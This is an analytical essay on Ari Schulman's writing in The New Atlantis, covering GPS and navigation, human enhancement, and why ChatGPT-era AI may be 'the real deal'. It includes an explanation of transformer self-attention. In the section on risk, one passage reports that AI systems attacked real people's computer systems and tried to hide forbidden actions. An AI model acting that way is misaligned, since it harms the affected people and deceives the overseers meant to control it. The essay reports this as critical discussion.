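Some transhumanists wanted to know what the writers of the blog Futurisms were in favour of. Kyle Munkittrick was a programme director at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. In April 2010 he wrote, in *New Atlantis’ Response to Hughes’ Problems of Transhumanism*, that he respected the blog because its writers didn't treat people like him as bad or insane, but complained that he knew only what they stood against. "Give me a why", he asked. Keiper told him that the blog existed to monitor and criticise the movement, and compared its writers to food critics, who don't cook but can help you find a better restaurant.

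Schulman explained his objection further in spring 2011 in *GPS and the End of the Road*, a long essay about travel. He had recently moved from Austin to the Washington area and bought a navigation device. At Seven Corners, a seven-way intersection in Virginia, it told him to bear left without making clear which left. At Dupont Circle, which has ten exits, the screen lagged about two seconds behind his car.

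He thought better software would not fix the problem, because GPS splits finding your way and driving into two tasks that you have to do at the same time. If you have learned a route in advance, you look for landmarks and turnings in the same places where you look for other cars, lanes and pedestrians, so finding your way and driving are parts of a single act of attention.

Scott Adams, who drew the comic strip *Dilbert*, had called GPS part of an "exobrain" that already makes us cyborgs. Schulman thought it did the opposite. Experienced drivers can feel how far the car extends around them, almost as if it were their own body, whereas learners have to think about it. Constant instructions come between a driver and the road and put him back in the position of a learner. So a device can give people a new ability and still leave them with less command of what they are doing.

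His evidence that GPS makes people worse drivers is thin. He cites a 2008 survey that found the devices had contributed to 300,000 crashes in the United Kingdom, but that figure doesn't account for the crashes they prevented. He admits that there seemed to be no research comparing GPS with memorised directions. He also doesn't want his case to depend on safety, since he expects driverless cars to deal with that. He isn't much moved by evidence that relying on GPS may shrink the hippocampus, a part of the brain used in navigation, because people could exercise it in other ways.

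His main argument would apply even to a device that navigated perfectly. He takes it partly from the novelist Walker Percy, who wrote that tourists at the Grand Canyon compare it with the postcard and hardly see the canyon itself. The first European to reach it, García López de Cárdenas, couldn't treat it as a view, because it was in his way. A boulder or a valley mattered to him as a danger, a shelter or a way through. Schulman thinks we still get to know places by having to act in them, and that finding our way is the most basic thing we have to do in a place. If a device does it for us, we arrive without having had any reason to notice where we were. He says we are freed from the burden of getting around but lose the freedom to explore and to discover what we can do.

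Schulman isn't asking people to give up machines. The progress that tamed the frontier ended the sort of adventure Huckleberry Finn had on the river, but it also produced the open road and the adventure in Jack Kerouac's *On the Road*. Schulman likes geocaching, in which people use GPS coordinates to hunt for hidden objects, and he built a website, the Austin Map Project, where people could put photographs on a map of the city. He also suggests how navigation software could be better. The drive from Little Compton, Rhode Island, to Boston's airport can be described in four steps by using route numbers, but Google Maps broke it into eighteen. A program that grouped the small steps together would help drivers learn the route, and would build on their own abilities rather than substitute for them.

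This suggestion weakens the essay's gloomier conclusions, because it means much of the loss comes from how companies design the devices. Schulman also writes mostly about people who would have made the trip anyway, but someone with a poor sense of direction might never have gone without GPS.

### The case for enhancement

The New Atlantis also published a defense of human enhancement, *The Case for Enhancing People*, by Ronald Bailey (2011), the science correspondent of *Reason* magazine. Bailey was replying to another contributor's claim that modern technology was making people less virtuous. Americans live much longer and healthier lives than they did a century ago, thanks to sanitation, better food and medicine, and Bailey asked whether anyone really thinks this has made them worse people. According to a summary on The New Atlantis's blog, he argued that enhancements would help people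 flourish and become more virtuous but would not dissolve their existential worries. The charge of utopianism doesn't fit this modest position, because people can want relief from disease without expecting it to solve every other problem.

Julia Galef (2010) attacked a different argument, which the philosopher Michael Sandel had made against genetic engineering. Sandel feared that a drive for mastery would destroy our appreciation of life as a gift. Galef summed this up as objecting to genetic engineering because "it's uppity". Her mockery doesn't apply to Schulman's argument about social pressure, which doesn't depend on seeing life as a gift. It is more relevant to the GPS essay, where he praises finding our way through a world we didn't make. That world also included smallpox, and few people regret that we no longer have to struggle with it.

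Kurt9 gave the best reply to Schulman's argument about pressure, at the end of the comments on the libertarian enhancement post. He said he understood the point about athletes and students, but he didn't take drugs to compete. He wanted to cure ageing and live for thousands of years, and he couldn't see why anyone should object.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't cover this wish, because health is good for you even if everyone else has it too. Suppose the study pill also improved each student's health by 4 points. If both took it, each could expect 7 points, compared with 5 if neither did. Refusing the pill would then leave them worse off, and refusing a treatment for ageing would let people die. Schulman said in the same thread that "many (perhaps most)" of the goals of enhancement are social, so he allowed for exceptions, and this is a very large one. Much longer lives could still harm other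 people, for instance if the old never gave up their jobs or political offices, but changing the rules about jobs and offices would be a better first response than letting people die.

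## Why did he decide in 2023 that AI should be taken seriously?

Schulman had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI fade, and he thought people who knew the field were right to distrust the next one. The wave that followed ChatGPT changed his mind. The new models could do many unrelated things, and they still impressed him after he read about how they worked. He made the case in *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, which The New Atlantis published in summer 2023 as part of the symposium "They're Here…", though he wrote only that the moment "might, just might" be real.

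### The man behind the curtain

Schulman calls the usual disappointment with AI the "man-behind-the-curtain effect". An AI system does something dazzling, then people look inside and find a narrow trick or a great deal of human labour. He traces this criticism to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot. ELIZA imitated a bored psychotherapist by reflecting people's remarks back to them. Weizenbaum told users that it was a few hundred lines of code and understood nothing, but they still asked for privacy and told it their secrets.

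ELIZA only seemed to understand people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, really could play chess, but its programmers had put enormous effort into tuning it specifically to beat Kasparov. So its win was weak evidence that computers would soon take over other mental work. Social media companies promised that machine learning would deal with hate speech, but large numbers of human moderators did most of the job.

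Schulman gives seven reasons why 2023 was different. Four concern the models' abilities, two concern how they grasp the world and learn to do so, and the last concerns their mistakes.

### What the models could do

He thought the new models were most notable for their range. A few adjustments would not enable even a perfect self-driving Tesla to run an air-traffic control centre or pass a medical school admission test. By his account, GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, scored in the 80th or 90th percentile on nearly every major academic test. He suggested asking ChatGPT how to apply for a US green card, then asking for the same tutorial as a Shakespearean sonnet in 1990s valley-girl slang. He expected the poem to be fairly persuasive, though perhaps not good.

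The models could also handle ordinary language. Google mostly matched the keywords in a question, so the grammar made little difference. It therefore answered "How tall was the president when JFK was born?" with the elevation of Kennedy's birthplace instead of the height of Woodrow Wilson, who was president in 1917. Cyc, the hand-built system Schulman had worked on, needed someone to translate the question into logical notation first. ChatGPT answered it in plain English with apparent ease.

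ChatGPT also had to fill in what the question left out. "President" could mean the president of Mexico or of the Ironworkers Union, but ChatGPT assumed the United States without having to ask. Schulman's other example depends even more on context:

> I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet.

Most people know at once that "it" is the raincoat. If you asked them why, they could tell you that a wet bathtub needs no help to dry, that putting a raincoat in a bathtub helps the raincoat and not the bathtub, and that when you tell someone where you left a thing, you are usually talking about the thing. But few people have thought this through, and they don't need to in order to understand the sentence.

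The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that AI might never manage this. He noticed that computers could prove theorems and play chess, but four-year-olds easily beat them at answering questions about very short children's stories. The rules of chess are all explicit, whereas a story relies on unstated context, some of which Dreyfus suspected could not be stated at all.

Schulman explains why with an example that Dreyfus took from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone asks whether the world began only five minutes ago. You could point to your memories or to old buildings, but a doubter can question those too, and so on without end. You normally just act as though the world has been here for a while, without having the sentence "The world is more than five minutes old" stored in your head. Schulman calls this unstated stance a posture. An engineer at Cyc could have entered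 any particular fact about bathtubs, but a posture lets you work out an endless number of facts as you need them.

ChatGPT could usually work out sentences like the one about the raincoat. Schulman concluded that the chatbot displayed what we would ordinarily call a posture, which would be a first for AI. He left open whether it had a posture or only imitated one persuasively.

The raincoat sentence is weak evidence by itself, because a program that had only learned that "raincoat" and "wet" often go together would also choose the raincoat. A better test is to change the ending to "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was empty", where the grammar is the same but "it" refers to the bathtub. AI researchers call such pairs Winograd schemas, and language models now handle them well. Dreyfus was right that engineers would not achieve this by writing all the context down. But he also thought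 our grasp of context depended on having a body and needs of our own, and the success of chatbots without either counts against that view.

Schulman's fourth reason is that ChatGPT is responsive. In 2006 Mark Halpern had written in The New Atlantis that the sign of thinking is "not giving correct answers, but responsive ones", and that no computer had come close. Schulman doubted that computers still fell so far short. ChatGPT contradicted itself and invented books for its bibliographies, but he found even these failures remarkable because they made it seem less like a calculating machine than like a student trying to impress a teacher. When users pointed out a mistake, it tried to correct itself, often imperfectly.

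He goes too far when he adds that ChatGPT "can account for itself". Cyc explains an answer by listing the steps it used, whereas a chatbot generates more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer. Schulman does grant that Cyc keeps an advantage where people need perfectly clear and reliable reasoning.

### How they learned it

ChatGPT seemed to contain very little ontology, the kind of explicit account of the world that Schulman had helped write at Cyc. It had learned its abilities from examples. If thousands of engineers had instead typed in facts about raincoats, it would have been another machine whose apparent intelligence came from the people behind it. Schulman argues that flexible abilities are more likely to be real when the method that produced them is also flexible.

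He supports this with examples of small systems. The New York Times had trained "BabyGPT" models on an ordinary laptop in a few hours. One learned from Jane Austen's novels and another from scripts of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and each then produced imitations of its source text. Google DeepMind had trained small humanoid robots to play soccer through trial and error in simulation, whereas earlier teams had needed intricate programming.

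These examples show that machines can learn without much hand-built knowledge, but Schulman concludes too much from them. He puts the BabyGPTs' results "in the same ballpark" as ChatGPT's. A model trained only on Austen might produce a sentence that sounds like her, but it could not correctly answer who was president in 1917. The breadth that impressed him came from training huge models on huge amounts of text. The soccer robots are a doubtful example of the new paradigm, since learning by trial and error is a separate technique that is much older than transformers.

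He also relies on Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, for the claim that transformers were uniting separate fields such as vision and language, so a breakthrough in one would help the others. That claim has held up well, and leading models now work with text and images together.

Schulman's last reason is that the models' errors are "alien" rather than nonsensical. Image generators at the time gave people too many teeth or fingers. To him these looked like the mistakes of a foreign intelligence, new to our bodies and our world, that was working out how parts fit into a whole, and not like mistakes of logic. But a program with no intelligence might make the same mistakes if it had learned that fingers usually appear next to other fingers but had not learned to count them. The extra fingers fit both explanations, so they give little support to his.

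### Is it "glorified autocomplete"?

Schulman presents transformers as a new paradigm and doesn't mention that they are neural networks, the technique that had disappointed him as a student. He could fairly answer that adding neurons to his textbook-matching program would not have produced ChatGPT, because researchers also needed a better design and far more data. But he had said he could not imagine arranging these building blocks into a grand edifice, and researchers later did so.

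He also rejects the description of ChatGPT as "glorified autocomplete". He explains that conventional autocomplete predicts the next one or few characters, adds them to the text and starts again. He thinks a key breakthrough was making a word's position in the sentence part of what the model learns.

This misplaces the difference, since language models still work one step at a time. They predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, add it to the text and repeat. The change is in how they compute the prediction. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the new design, the transformer, in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Many earlier language networks read a text word by word and kept a running summary of it, so details from far back tended to fade. A transformer uses self-attention, which lets each token draw directly on other tokens, however far away they are.

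For every token, the network computes a query (roughly, what the token is looking for), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the information it passes on). Each is a list of numbers. The network compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to get a score for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

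Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of each key, stops the scores from growing too large. Softmax then turns the scores into weights.

Suppose a model has reached "wet" in the raincoat sentence, and "raincoat" gets a score of 2 and "bathtub" a score of 0. If we ignore the other words, softmax gives "raincoat" a weight of about 0.88 and "bathtub" about 0.12, so the model's updated representation of "wet" draws mostly on "raincoat". The scores are invented, and a real model repeats the operation many times in parallel and through many layers, but the example shows how the rest of a sentence can affect the model's representation of a word. The network learns from examples how to compute its queries, keys and values, so nobody writes a rule about raincoats.

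Word position matters, but mainly because self-attention alone doesn't account for word order and would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. Designers therefore have to add information about position, which networks that processed one word after another already had. Schulman is right that the older approach was slow. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, which made it practical to train on far more text.

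His conclusion holds even though the explanation is faulty. Calling ChatGPT autocomplete correctly describes how it produces text, but not how much a program has to work out to predict well. To complete the sentence "When JFK was born, the president's height was", a model needs some way of getting from Kennedy to Wilson, who was president at the time.

### Does intelligence require consciousness?

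Schulman still thought that anyone who saw consciousness in ChatGPT was deceived. He writes that transformers lack consciousness and therefore fall short of full intelligence. He gives no argument for either claim.

The second half is doubtful even on his own account. He says that people understand the raincoat sentence without thinking about it, from a posture they largely don't notice. If so, much of our grasp of the world is unconscious, and it is hard to see why a machine would need consciousness to have something similar. His 2009 definition of strong AI also listed intelligence and consciousness as separate achievements.

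He could reply that our unconscious skills belong to a conscious creature, and that nothing can matter to a being without experience. That may be a good reason to say a chatbot doesn't care whether the raincoat dries. But it doesn't show that the chatbot has misunderstood the sentence or will fail at tasks that require intelligence. The first half of his claim may well be true, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, so his certainty isn't justified.

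### What he feared

In 2023 the technology industry was preoccupied with existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes control from it. Schulman thought it right to worry about this, but found it hard to imagine a plausible path from the new models to anything like Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. He feared that focusing too much on extinction would distract from less apocalyptic but more likely disruption, such as "dramatic upheavals in jobs".

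Part of such a path is now easier to imagine. Lindsey reported in 2026 that AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. These incidents are very far from extinction, but they make it harder to dismiss the idea that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes.

His prediction about jobs is hard to test because he gave no date and didn't say how many jobs he meant. It could describe a slow fall in hiring as well as a wave of layoffs.

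He also expected people to reduce AI to familiar complaints about "misinformation", "privacy" and "disparate impact" (unequal effects on different groups). He thought these were too narrow because of how the public backlash against social media had gone. Critics had accused Facebook of something close to mind control, for which he says there was never any evidence, but then proposed modest remedies such as better privacy standards and more responsible executives. The companies could promise to do better without considering whether their product was bad for people however well they ran it. Schulman thinks social media has turned out to be inherently antihuman, but he considered it too early to say this of AI.

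He explained his objection to the misinformation frame in December 2024 at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. According to an excerpt in The New Atlantis, he said that campaigns against misinformation treat it as a problem of supply. But people look for alternative sources, he argued, because they suspect the authorities of controlling what they hear, so attempts at control confirm the suspicion and increase the demand. This is plausible, but he gives no measure of how strong the effect is. Some false claims also spread among people who have no particular distrust of authority, and limiting the supply might still help in those cases.

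Schulman also gives too little weight to privacy and unequal treatment. Someone denied a loan because of a biased model has suffered a definite wrong, which a court can address. He is more convincing if he means only that fixing such wrongs would leave larger questions unanswered.

### The AI essays he has edited

Not all the other contributors to the 2023 symposium shared his view of the stakes. The New Atlantis' *Mind & Human Nature* page lists eight pieces. Adam Elkus argued that predictions of an AI apocalypse overrate the power of raw intelligence. Brian J. A. Boyd asked whether we should celebrate if AI destroys jobs that are already pointless. Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, explained why he had "fired" his AI agent.

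Readers can't infer Schulman's opinions from what he publishes. In The New Atlantis' *The Editors Interview The Editors* (2024), he says he asks whether a submission has a cohering force behind it and why it matters to someone living in America now, not whether he agrees with it.

The New Atlantis has kept returning to AI. According to the journal's summary, Robert Bellafiore's summer 2025 essay "Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins" describes a dilemma in the race with China. America could win by embracing technologies that make it more like its enemy, or protect itself from them and risk subjection to a totalitarian power. *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors*, also in the journal, takes up the cultural complaint that language models give us endless copies of what we already are when we want something new.

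Much of the Summer 2026 issue is about AI. It includes an essay on losing the craft of coding (The New Atlantis, 2026). In *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, Andrews and McCants (2026) argue that AI is already eroding the human judgment that legitimate legal action depends on, but that prosecutors could use it as a helpful tool.

In *The Big Drift*, Lazarus (2026) imagines a graduate in 2027 who sends out hundreds of applications and gets no offers. Junior employees have traditionally done routine work while learning to do harder work. If AI does the routine work, companies hire fewer junior employees, and there are no layoffs to make the news. Lazarus calls his story a parable and includes a case that complicates it. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of about 700 customer service agents, but by mid-2025 the company was hiring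 people again to improve quality.

In *You Don't Have to Use AI*, East (2026) tells readers they are free to refuse it. He argues that the more disruptive a technology seems, the more slowly we should adopt it, and that people who call it inevitable give no reason to welcome it. Schulman's 2009 argument about enhancement is a good objection to this. If most of your competitors use a technology, refusing it can put you at a great disadvantage even when nobody forces you to use it. East accepts that refusing may have drawbacks, but thinks it is reasonable whatever they turn out to be.

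Schulman has a closer connection to the issue's lead essay. In 2024, M. Anthony Mills called in the journal for a presidential council on AI, modelled on George W. Bush's council on bioethics. The White House didn't create one, so AEI set up its own, according to the editor's note to The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026). Mills, who leads the council, said at its launch on February 23, 2026, that it would offer practical resources to "balance innovation with prudence", according to Catholic World Report's *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity* (2026).

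The lead essay is the council's founding document. Boyd argues in *Off-Loading Ourselves* that we should ask who we are and who we hope to become before asking what to do about AI. He considers job loss, bias and the trade-off between speed and safety vital questions, but not the deepest ones. Schulman is one of the council's nineteen members, but not one of the three people credited with the text. The argument resembles his complaint about narrow frames, although in 2023 he had named upheaval in jobs as something that deserved more attention.

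### Working with the Cosmos Institute

Schulman has also pursued the subject through the Cosmos Institute, which funds and teaches people who want to build AI for human flourishing. The institute's *Announcing the Second Cohort of Cosmos Grants* lists him as a recipient, for essays on human agency in an increasingly automated world. In January 2025 he signed a statement by conservative writers and policy experts on making technology serve families. The Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025) gives his affiliations as The New Atlantis and Cosmos Ventures.

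The following month he interviewed Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted the technology industry and the family to join forces against an overbearing state. He pointed out that social conservatives had treated technology as the villain for years, and asked whether she thought they had been wrong. She replied that critics worried too much about digital technology, now especially AI, and should worry more about biotechnology, according to The New Atlantis' *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*.

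In July 2025 he moderated a panel for Cosmos at St. John's College, a school known for teaching the Great Books. The New Atlantis gives the panel's title as "AI and the Development of Human Capacities". A blog post, *AI and the Great Books*, describes an event with the same title, where a panel discussed what becomes of great literature when machines can write. This was probably the panel he moderated.

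Cosmos Institute's *5 Top Takeaways* summarises that discussion without saying who held which view. The panel asked whether a book can be great if no mind suffered for it. Augustine's *Confessions* would lose what matters most without Augustine's life behind it, but *Frankenstein* might raise deep questions whoever wrote it. The panel also discussed AI tutors, which could help more children with difficult ideas but might leave them passive or isolated. The participants' hopes included using AI to connect learners with each other, though the summary also raises the question of whether learning needs company at all.
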